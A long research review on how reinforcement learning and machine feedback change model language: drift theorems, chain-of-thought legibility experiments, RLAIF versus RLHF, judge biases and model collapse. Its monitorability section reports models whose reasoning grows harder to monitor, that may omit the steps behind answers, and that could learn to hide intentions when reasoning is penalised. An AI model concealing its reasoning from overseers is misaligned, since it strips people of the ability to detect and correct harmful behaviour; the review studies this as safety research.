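Sullivan and Koller tried to establish when verifiable rewards cause drift. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[ D( P(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) ) ],

averaged over the questions people ask. P is the distribution of human language, and both P and π cover the reasoning and the answer together. This is the KL divergence in the direction that penalises a model for no longer producing what people produce.

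With that choice, the drift can stay low even if a reader meets a lot of gibberish, because it measures how much human language has gone missing. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do half the time and gibberish the other half. Everything people would write is half as likely as it should be, so the drift is only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

Theorem 1 concerns training with verifiable rewards. Sullivan and Koller treat a training run as any series of models whose expected reward never falls, and prove that

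sup LD(π) = ∞,

where the supremum is over the final models of all such runs. The proof mixes the original model with one that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, then gives the right answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls and the drift increases without limit. This shows that the reward permits unlimited drift, but not that real training will produce it.

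Theorem 2 concerns supervised fine-tuning. Here there is always a finite number γ such that

sup LD(π) ≤ γ,

because the model has to keep giving a reasonable probability to the texts in a fixed dataset. But γ can be huge. It grows with the largest ratio between how likely people are to write a text and how likely the dataset is to contain it. If a machine wrote the examples, the bound keeps the model near machine text, which may be far from human text.

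Theorem 3 is the most worrying if it means what Sullivan and Koller suggest. Let B(ε) be the set of all models with drift of at most ε, and R(π) the expected reward. Then for every ε there is a larger δ such that

max R(π) over B(δ) > max R(π) over B(ε).

Loosening any limit on drift would allow a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must give up some performance to keep reasoning readable during such training.

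### Why better answers count as drift

The theorem holds because people sometimes give wrong answers, while a model that earns the highest reward never does. A model that gives zero probability to something people do has infinite divergence from them, even if it reasons in ordinary English.

The divergence splits into two parts:

D(P ‖ π) = D( P(z) ‖ π(z) ) + E[ D( P(y|z) ‖ π(y|z) ) ].

One part compares the reasoning, and the other compares the answers that follow it. Suppose the model writes the same chains of thought as people, with the same probabilities, so that the reasoning part is zero. After each chain, people give the right answer 60% of the time and the model gives it 99% of the time. The total drift is then

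0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.18 nats.

If the model is right 99.99% of the time, the drift is about 3.01 nats, even though every word of the reasoning is unchanged. In this example, each tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.92 nats. By this measure, the model that is right 99% of the time has drifted further than the one that writes gibberish half the time.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They accept that the answers alone can drift, but argue that this changes what the reasoning means. If a model repeats the wrong reasoning people usually give for a problem but then gives the right answer, the reasoning no longer means the same thing to the model as it does to a reader.

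They have a point about that case, and such a model would be hard to monitor. But a model can also improve by writing good human reasoning more often. Suppose people write a sound argument with the right answer 60% of the time and a flawed argument with a wrong answer 40% of the time. A model that writes the same sound arguments 99% of the time has again drifted by 1.18 nats, this time entirely in its reasoning. Its words all keep their meanings, and its reasoning is easier to follow than that of the people it learned from.

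Correct reasoning about problems that people rarely solve is also rare in human text, but it can still be readable. For example, mathematicians can often follow a proof that they would never have found.

Theorem 3 therefore shows only that a model cannot imitate human mistakes perfectly and also avoid them, not that its reasoning must become illegible. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they have not established how much drift practical training requires, and they have not yet tested the theorem in an experiment. Finding out whether keeping reasoning readable reduces performance requires training models and measuring both.

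### Three small models and school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller tested how much drift verifiable rewards cause in practice. They took three small pretrained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They trained each model with two methods, supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and a version of GRPO, and used five random seeds for each method, for 30 runs in all.

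To measure legibility, the researchers cut each chain of thought at ten points, from the start to 90% of the way through. Three other small models saw the partial reasoning, but not the question, and tried to predict the answer the first model had given. Reasoning counted as more legible if they succeeded more often. In a further test, the readers were models of the same type as the first, trained in the same way from different random seeds.

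The legibility columns in the table show the area between the two curves, calculated as the reinforcement learning result minus the supervised one. Negative numbers mean that reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow.

| Model | Right before training | Right after reinforcement learning | Right after supervised fine-tuning | Legibility to other models | Legibility to other seeds |
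|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

When Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, the differences in legibility to other models were much the same (−0.28, −0.18 and +0.01).

Qwen hardly drifted because it had little to learn. Before training, it often solved the problem but then went on to invent and answer new questions, so its final answer was wrong. The 61% is the share of problems where either its first or its last answer was right. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few problems at first and had to find new ways of working, which allowed new ways of writing to develop.

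Models trained from different seeds had trouble following each other's reasoning for the same reason that separately trained Hanabi agents misread each other's hints. The reward did not favour one wording over another, so each model's wording drifted in its own direction. The Qwen models stayed close to their common starting point and could follow each other's reasoning well. If large models drift apart in the same way, a sister model trained on the same tasks might not be a reliable monitor.

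The drift was mild compared with GPT-5's "Ear illusions". Asked about the price of grooming a dog, a Llama model wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100." In another problem, it had to subtract 2 from 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23". A person can work out what both lines mean. Sullivan and Koller also checked that the models used their written reasoning. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning from a different problem, the probability of the original answer fell sharply.

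With only three models, though, the explanation for Qwen is based on one case, and Qwen was also much better at mathematics than the others. The legibility score may reflect more than how clear the language is. The reinforcement learning models often restated the problem's facts before calculating, and reasoning that reaches its key numbers later is harder to predict from a partial text even if every sentence is clear.

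### Prose written for users

Users rarely see a model's full chain of thought, but many have complained about the prose they do see. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style people call "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means only owners can merge.

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, measured features that earlier research has linked to difficulty in reading:

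- relative clauses that leave out "that", as in "the job you hate";
- verbs made from nouns, as in "calendar it";
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in a conversation "eating its own tail";
- stacks of three or more nouns, as in "horror movie soundtrack generator";
- long gaps between words that belong together grammatically;
- pairs of words that never occur in a reference collection, and word sequences that are hard to predict from it.

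They collected casual conversations, coding sessions and school essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. To separate style from content, they translated each sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature becomes rarer after this round trip, the model could have expressed the same content without it.

Nearly all of the nine larger models used more rare word pairs than translated versions of their text, and most used more noun-verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that". Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so any writer's text might show this difference. But translation made little or no difference to the text of two small Llama models and the basic version of Olmo, an open model family, which suggests the larger models' style is unusual.

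All nine larger models also used more inanimate grammatical subjects and rare word sequences than people did. The human data for these two features come only from essays by American school students, who may write more simply than professionals.

The best clue about the cause comes from Olmo, whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. The differences were larger in the version trained to follow instructions than in the base model, and larger still in the reasoning model, which looked much like the frontier models. This fits the idea that reasoning training makes prose denser. But each stage adds new data as well as new rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of verifiable rewards. It also covers few kinds of writing, since the base model wrote only essays.

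One result suggests the trend can be reversed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on 19 of 21 comparisons of these features, and in eight the margins of error did not overlap. Clark and colleagues do not know what Anthropic changed. They also analysed only the replies meant for users, so Opus 5.5's private reasoning may not have become clearer. No readers took part in the study, so it does not show how much easier the newer model is to understand.

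### What a penalty on length does

Clark and colleagues suspect that training for mathematics and code favours dense writing, because a model has limited room to write and nobody has to read the result. Human feedback may even have pulled the other way, since earlier research found that it rewards longer answers. (Human raters have caused other oddities, such as overused words.)

They tested the idea on a small Qwen model that turned descriptions of events into English sentences. Its reward for each sentence was

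R = 1 if the sentence is correct, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens,

where tokens are words or pieces of words. Many sentences could take a longer or a shorter form, such as "the book that the professor wrote" and "the book the professor wrote". People use both and choose according to context.

The researchers varied the length penalty λ and the weight β of a KL penalty for leaving the original model. If the short form saves Δ tokens, the best possible model satisfies

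log( short / long ) = log( short / long in the original model ) + λΔ / β.

Suppose the original model uses each form half the time and the short one saves one token. With β at 0.04, a length penalty of 0.01 raises the share of short forms to about 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to about 92%. Under this formula, without a KL penalty, any length penalty will eventually eliminate the longer form.

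The experiment followed this pattern. With any length penalty and no KL penalty, the model left out "that" in over 98% of cases in both constructions it had practised. With the KL penalty, the change was more gradual.

In the runs without either penalty, some seeds ended up always using the short form and others never using it, although both earned the same reward. Each run could thus settle on its own convention without a partner, through repeated training on the model's own output.

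The preference for short forms also had a limited effect on constructions that the model had not practised. The model began to leave out "that" in phrases like "sure that the door was locked". Of four less closely related constructions, only one changed. The model shifted from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", but only without the KL penalty.

A length penalty can therefore explain why a model leaves out optional words. The experiment did not test whether the penalty also leads to stacked nouns, new verbs or inanimate subjects. The limited transfer makes it doubtful that one small training pressure accounts for the whole style.

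### Training models to reason readably

Several experiments from 2026 tried to make reasoning more legible directly. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, rewarded a model when other models could follow it. Their method, REMUL, works as follows:

1. The speaker, a reasoning model, writes a chain of thought and an answer.
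2. The program cuts the chain at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
3. Three listener models of different types each continue from every cut and give an answer.
4. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine answers that matches its own, right or wrong.
5. After this training, the speaker learns from correct answers through supervised fine-tuning, which leaves the reasoning out of the loss.

The table gives averages over four sets of reasoning problems for the model Qwen3-14B. Another language model rated legibility, shown here out of 100.

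| Training | Accuracy (%) | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 93.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0 | 91.1 |
| Reward for agreement with listeners | 48.1 | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 93.2 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 94.1 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the reasoning about two points less legible. Rewarding only agreement made it more legible but lowered accuracy by about three points, and adding the two rewards together worked badly. REMUL, which teaches the two goals separately, worked much better. Compared with training for correctness alone, it was about one point less accurate but three points more legible.

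REMUL needed varied listeners. When all three were copies of the speaker, the model stayed accurate, but its reasoning less often showed when a hint in the question had changed its answer. Similarly, in Overcooked, practice with many different partners produced an agent that also worked with people. However, REMUL's listeners were all language models, so habits they share could still confuse a human reader.

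REMUL started with an ordinary reasoning model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead made a model's reasoning worse on purpose, then tested whether they could repair it. They first trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B with a length penalty for 200 steps. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and for including all the necessary steps. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a set of science questions.

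They then rewarded each chain of thought z for making the output o that followed it easier to predict than other chains for the same question did:

r = ( log π(o|x, z) − log of the average of π(o|x, z′) ) / length of o,

where the average runs over all the chains z′ sampled for the question, including z. A model could earn this reward with a private code, so a second term penalised it for changing which outputs follow a given chain.

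This training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in reasoning length. On two other sets of problems, it recovered 42% and 24% of the lost score, and the model's accuracy stayed the same or improved.

The method might work less well on a model that already uses words with private meanings. The penalty compares the model with its state at the start of the repair, so it discourages the model from developing new private meanings but also from dropping existing ones. In this experiment, the damage consisted of missing and compressed steps, which the model could write out again.

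A broader survey suggests that more accurate models often write less legible reasoning, though not always. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 open reasoning models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. Reasoning from more accurate models tended to help less (a correlation of −0.39), and its length did not explain this. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh for helpfulness, while Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first and was also among the three most accurate.

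Roytburg and colleagues also found that the scores from open reward models did not track how much a piece of reasoning helped weaker models. A developer who used such a reward model to make reasoning readable again might therefore see little improvement.

People could judge readability directly, but apparently no one has published a test of whether training on their ratings makes reasoning readable again. In all three of these studies, the readers and raters were machines. Training on ratings of a chain of thought also carries a risk. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning can teach a model to hide its intentions while behaving as before. Rewarding clear writing is less direct, but it could also teach a model to write clear reasoning that leaves something out.

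### Readable reasoning the model may not need

Davies and Bearman reviewed what the leading companies had disclosed about their models by October 2026. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that bad behaviour was harder to detect from its reasoning. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative.

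A model's written reasoning can be readable but incomplete. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra could complete many more tasks without writing any chain of thought. If a model can solve a problem internally, it may leave out the steps that produced its answer, and rewarding readable writing won't reveal them.

Davies and Bearman recommend that companies publish a standard legibility score, along with separate measures of whether the reasoning is faithful and whether it helps monitors catch harmful behaviour. They also want qualified outsiders to see the raw chains of thought and relevant details of the model's design. Each of the three companies had disclosed only some of this information.

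## Machine judges in place of human ones

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a summary is clear or a reply is tactful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge these qualities, which is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judges with another language model, so the model in training learns to produce what that model rates highly, which may differ from what people prefer.

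### Constitutional AI

The method began at Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to handle harmful requests without asking anyone to label its answers as harmful or harmless. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless. It answered harmful prompts, criticised its own answers and rewrote them, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten versions. Reinforcement learning then worked as follows:

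1. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to a prompt.
2. A judging model reads the conversation, both answers and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
3. The program takes the probabilities that the judge gives to the replies "A" and "B" and scales them to add up to one. The share for A, called p, becomes the label for this pair.
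4. A reward model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these labels.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Reward models usually turn scores into a predicted choice with the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(r_A − r_B) ) ),

so the best fit to a label p is r_A − r_B = log( p / (1 − p) ). If the judge gives A a 73% share, A should score about one point more than B.

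People still shaped the result. The researchers wrote the principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and crowd workers wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. People also made all the comparisons about helpfulness. The reward model learned from 135,296 of these and from 182,831 machine comparisons about harm, so people supplied 43% of its training comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes a later variant, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model extracts the principles from people's choices.

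Crowd workers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison somewhat favored the new assistant, because these workers had instructions to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, while the older assistant's labels came from a period when workers often rewarded evasion.

When training went on too long, the assistant scolded users too harshly or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues reduced this by rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction, and by using the judge's probabilities as labels instead of treating each of its choices as certain.

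### RLAIF against RLHF

The strongest evidence that machine judges can replace people comes from a Google paper, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had a large model, PaLM 2 L, relabel comparisons that people had already labelled. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the machine labels, then used each to train a much smaller model. Human raters ranked the outputs for about 2,000 prompts, with three raters for each.

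The table shows how often raters preferred one model's output to another's. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and raters tend to like longer answers, so the researchers also estimated these rates for outputs of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
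| RLHF over the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In a third task, raters judged whether replies to risky prompts were harmless. They approved 88% of the RLAIF model's replies, 76% of the RLHF model's and 64% of the starting model's. Lee and colleagues also estimate that machine labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

The two reward models differed more than these results suggest. On summaries, the one trained on human labels predicted people's choices 79.3% of the time, and the one trained on machine labels 74.2%. The gap was wider in helpful dialogue, at 76.0% against 67.8%. Two models can therefore please raters equally often even though the reward models used to train them disagree about many individual answers. A win rate also provides little information about style. The researchers noticed run-on sentences in some RLAIF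 summaries and invented details in some RLHF ones, but a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference.

A strong judge can also improve a weaker model by passing on some of its ability, regardless of the judge's taste. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this explained most of the gains in popular open models. Developers typically fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on choices by the stronger GPT-4. This second step often raised win rates by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own answers, without reinforcement learning, worked as well or better for every model the researchers tried. Training on GPT-4's choices added little or nothing when GPT-4 had also supplied the answers.

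Sharma and colleagues suggest that a judge cannot help a model much if the model never produces a good answer for the judge to pick. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from choices among the student's answers.

Their criticism does not fully explain Google's results. When Lee and colleagues used a judge of the same size as the model in training, people still preferred the trained summaries 68% of the time. The judge was poor. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of comparisons, and in 56% of cases it picked the same position after the two summaries were swapped. The Google study also used human raters, whereas Sharma and colleagues used the same model to give feedback and to score the final result, so their experiment does not show whether people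 would have liked the outputs.

Both studies used models that are long out of date, and direct comparisons of RLAIF and RLHF with models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. Smaller recent tests suggest that machines and people still usually agree on which model is better, but not on how much better. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four machine judges, by majority verdict, preferred a newly trained model to its earlier version in 63.3% of comparisons and the earlier version in 13.3%. Human annotators preferred the new model in 50.7% and the earlier one in 8.7%, and declared more ties.

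*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared machine-made labels with 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. In a small test, people preferred the model trained on machine labels with one training method, but the model trained on the original labels with another.

Developers now use machine judges for far more than they did in these early experiments. According to Lambert, they first used them to label pairs of answers, then for evaluation, and then to give rewards based on written marking criteria in tasks without a checkable answer.

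### A preference for machine-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour machine-written text over human-written text. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions. The same models then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair of texts in both orders.

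Machine prose might be better, so the researchers also asked 13 human assistants to choose, without telling them who had written each text. Six assistants worked on each set. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Item | Text by GPT-4: people | Text by GPT-4: models | Text by GPT-3.5: people | Text by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
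| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is largest for products, where people usually preferred the human description and the models usually preferred the machine one. It is much smaller for papers and films, and it disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary because they had so few human judges.

The models might have favoured machine prose in general, or each might have favoured its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated the two by reanalysing 21,828 of the models' choices with the equation

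y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + e_ij.

Here y_ij is how often model j chose text by model i over the human text, μ is the overall average, a_i is the general appeal of model i's writing, and b_j is model j's overall tendency to choose machine text. γ applies only when a model judges its own writing, and e_ij is the residual.

The estimate of γ, the models' extra preference for their own prose, was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of five points, so any such preference was probably small. By contrast, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and notes that the question bears on the company's business. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

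### Preference for a model's own text and its relatives'

Other studies find that some judges favour their own answers, but the effect varies. Żatuchin summarises work by Yang, Hu and colleagues in which 20 judges compared their own answers with another model's answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

A strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is right, so measurements of self-preference need to control for quality. Żatuchin reports that Chen, Wei and colleagues found that correctness explained most of the apparent bias of strong judges on tasks with checkable answers. Style accounts for some of the rest. When Chen, Wang and colleagues rewrote both answers in the same style, self-preference fell by a third to a half.

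Judges can also favour models from their own family, such as other versions of GPT. According to Żatuchin, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues compared nine judges' marks for answers to clinical questions with physicians' judgements. The extra credit for models from the same family was 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Google's Gemma models. These effects are much smaller than the 53-point gap between people and machines on GPT-4's product descriptions, though the tasks and scales differ.

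A judge may also be related to a model through the model's training data. Many developers train a student on text from a strong model and then use that same model to grade the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this with three teachers: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each teacher answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two small pretrained models on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged contests between the students on two standard benchmarks.

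Let a be the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher, and b the win rate it gets from the other teacher. The preference leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

( a − (a + b)/2 ) / ( (a + b)/2 ) = (a − b) / (a + b).

If each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
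|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The students had picked up enough of their teacher's style that the teacher favoured their answers, at least when Gemini was one of the judges. This bias grew with the share of synthetic data in the student's training and was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn surface features, such as formatting, that recur throughout the teacher's answers.

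The main experiment had no human judges, so it cannot show which teacher was closer to human taste. The score also measures only disagreement between the two machines. If GPT-4o and Llama both favoured a style that people dislike, the score could still be zero.

### How a shared bias reaches the trained model

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is written in a style that judges choose 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly gives the style an extra log(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2 points. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible model multiplies the odds of using the style by

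exp( 0.2 / β ).

With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a style that appeared in half of the model's answers would appear in 88% of them. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but the calculation shows how a mild preference in the judge can become a strong habit in the model. The KL penalty slows the change but doesn't distinguish a taste the machines share from a real improvement.

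Developers often try to make machine judgements more reliable by using several judges and checking whether they agree. This helps with errors that differ from judge to judge. Write judge j's score for answer i as

s_ij = q_i + b_i + e_ij,

where q_i is the quality people would see, b_i is a bias that all the judges share and e_ij is the judge's own error. Averaging over many judges shrinks the last term towards zero but leaves b_i untouched.

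A shared bias can increase agreement between judges. Suppose quality and each judge's individual error vary independently and by the same amount. Without a shared bias, two judges' scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.71 with quality. Adding a shared bias that varies by the same amount raises the correlation between judges to 0.67 but lowers each judge's correlation with quality to 0.58.

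Laurito and colleagues' product test is a real example. A panel of their five models would have seemed nearly unanimous in preferring GPT-4's descriptions, while most of the human choices went against them. Machine judges also share a bias related to length. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared machine and human ratings of how wordy various answers were. The machine ratings correlated with the answers' actual length at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. People evidently meant something other than length by wordiness, though the machines may have measured length more accurately.

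When every available AI judge has learned the same bias, only a comparison with human judgments can expose it. Swapping the order of the answers corrects for a judge that favours the first one, and adding judges from other companies dilutes a judge's preference for related models, but neither helps with a bias that all the judges share.

### Biases in human feedback

Human feedback does not always correct a model's habits, and it can create new ones. Anthropic's earlier assistant became evasive because crowd workers rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. The machine judge, guided by written principles, helped remove the habit. The adjusted win rates in the Google study suggest that human raters also tend to reward length.

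Human feedback may also be one source of the vocabulary now associated with AI, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared how two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version had only pretraining, while the other also had training to follow instructions and match human preferences. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the pretrained version to 51.4 in the other, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The second version used 814 words significantly more often than the first, and 813 of these were also more frequent in its output than in the human-written abstracts.

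The two versions differ in more than human feedback, so Juzek and Ward also tested directly whether people prefer the overused words. They recruited 400 people in Africa and Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. The study used 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In each pair, one abstract contained many of the words that Llama had come to overuse and the other contained few. The researchers dropped participants who failed attention checks or answered too fast. In the remaining 4,039 choices, people preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time (p < 0.01).

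That is a slight preference, and the researchers had chosen pairs that differed as much as possible. But by the same calculation as before, a reward model that learned it would raise the share of such texts from 50% to about 72% with β at 0.1. Small preferences among raters could therefore produce noticeable habits in a model, although Juzek and Ward did not train one to test this. They also did not test "delve" itself, because they removed abstracts with the best-known AI words, which participants might have recognised.

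The people who rate answers are also different from the people who read them. A word that seems apt to a rater in one country may seem stilted to a user in another. Juzek and Ward describe this as a possible mismatch between the two groups' expectations. Correcting a model with human feedback therefore means choosing whose conventions it should follow.

Even the same raters can give conflicting signals. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) asked annotators to score answers individually and to choose the one they preferred from a pair. The scores and choices disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators. So the form of the question also affects what a reward model learns.

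### Combining human and machine labels

Human labels are scarce and machine labels are biased, so developers might use a small number of human labels to correct a large number of machine ones. Constitutional AI combined the two by subject, with people judging helpfulness and a model judging harm. It still required 135,296 human choices, and because these covered only helpfulness, they could not directly correct the model's judgments of harm.

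Lee and colleagues instead trained a reward model on both human and machine judgements of summaries, using a human dataset of about 92,000 comparisons. The resulting model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not significant. With so many human labels, the machine ones may have added little. The researchers suggest using far more machine labels than human ones, or training on machine feedback first and human feedback afterwards, but tried neither.

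Other methods start from a smaller set of human labels. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a small model learns from some labelled comparisons and then labels the rest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent work that combines plentiful, biased machine labels with a limited number of good human ones and proves that this can recover people's preferences under certain conditions. It remains unclear how few human labels are enough for a present-day assistant.

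Another idea is to let machines handle easy comparisons and send the hard ones to people, but it is difficult to tell which are hard. If a developer sends people only the cases where machine judges disagree or are unsure, people will rarely see the cases where the judges confidently share a mistake. Most of GPT-4's product descriptions, for example, would not have been sent to people. A developer therefore also needs human judgements on a random sample, including cases that look settled.

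The size of that sample depends on the size of the bias. Suppose machine judges favour some style 55% of the time, and a developer wants to know whether people share this preference or are indifferent. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, this takes about 780 independent human comparisons. Detecting a preference as slight as the 52.4% that Juzek and Ward found takes about 3,400. Both numbers are small compared with the tens of thousands of labels in a typical RLHF dataset, but they cover only one style. The developer also has to suspect a bias towards that style in advance, and find pairs of answers that differ in little else.

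## Models trained on text from earlier models

A machine judge influences a model through its reward, and earlier models can also influence it through its training text. Developers generate some of that text with earlier models and collect more model-written text from the web. When models are repeatedly trained on such text, rare material tends to disappear, even if nobody prefers one kind of text to another. Researchers call this model collapse and disagree about how serious it is. Training on model-written text can also spread a preference that a reward created, as in the case OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes.

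### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

Suppose a model has to learn a single quantity that follows a normal distribution. Draw 100 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from that one, and so on. The standard way to fit is maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution that makes the samples most probable. It measures the spread around the samples' own mean, which always lies a little closer to them than the true mean does. With n samples, the variance therefore shrinks slightly on average:

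E[new variance] = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

For n = 100 the factor is 0.99. After 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99^100, or about 37% of the original.

The loss of variance affects rare values most. Before the first round, values at least three standard deviations from the mean came up about once in 370 draws. With 37% of the variance left and the mean unchanged, that cutoff is almost five of the new standard deviations from the mean, and values at or beyond it come up about once in 1.4 million draws.

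Each refit also shifts the mean at random, and nothing corrects the shift, so after 100 rounds the mean has typically moved by about 0.8 of an original standard deviation. Two chains that start from the same distribution will usually end up with different means, much as separately trained Hanabi agents end up with different conventions.

The 37% is also an average, raised by a few chains that keep a lot of variance. The median chain keeps only about 13%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the single chain is what matters, because a developer can't afford to train a large language model many times and average the results.

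Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays the same from round to round. But the median chain still loses about 64% of its variance in 100 rounds. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the distance grows only because the mean wanders.

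### Rare words and minority usage

If a model reproduced the word frequencies of its training text exactly and wrote a new corpus of the same size, a word that appeared once in the training text would have about a 37% chance of being absent from the new corpus. The next model would never see the missing word, so the word could not come back.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens. If a word occurs c times in the original corpus, the chance that it has disappeared after k generations is close to

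exp( −c · g_k ), with g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp( −g_k ).

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Gone after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | 14% |

A word that is ten times as common as another lasts for roughly ten times as many rounds of training before it is forgotten. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a model could take very many rounds to forget relatively frequent words.

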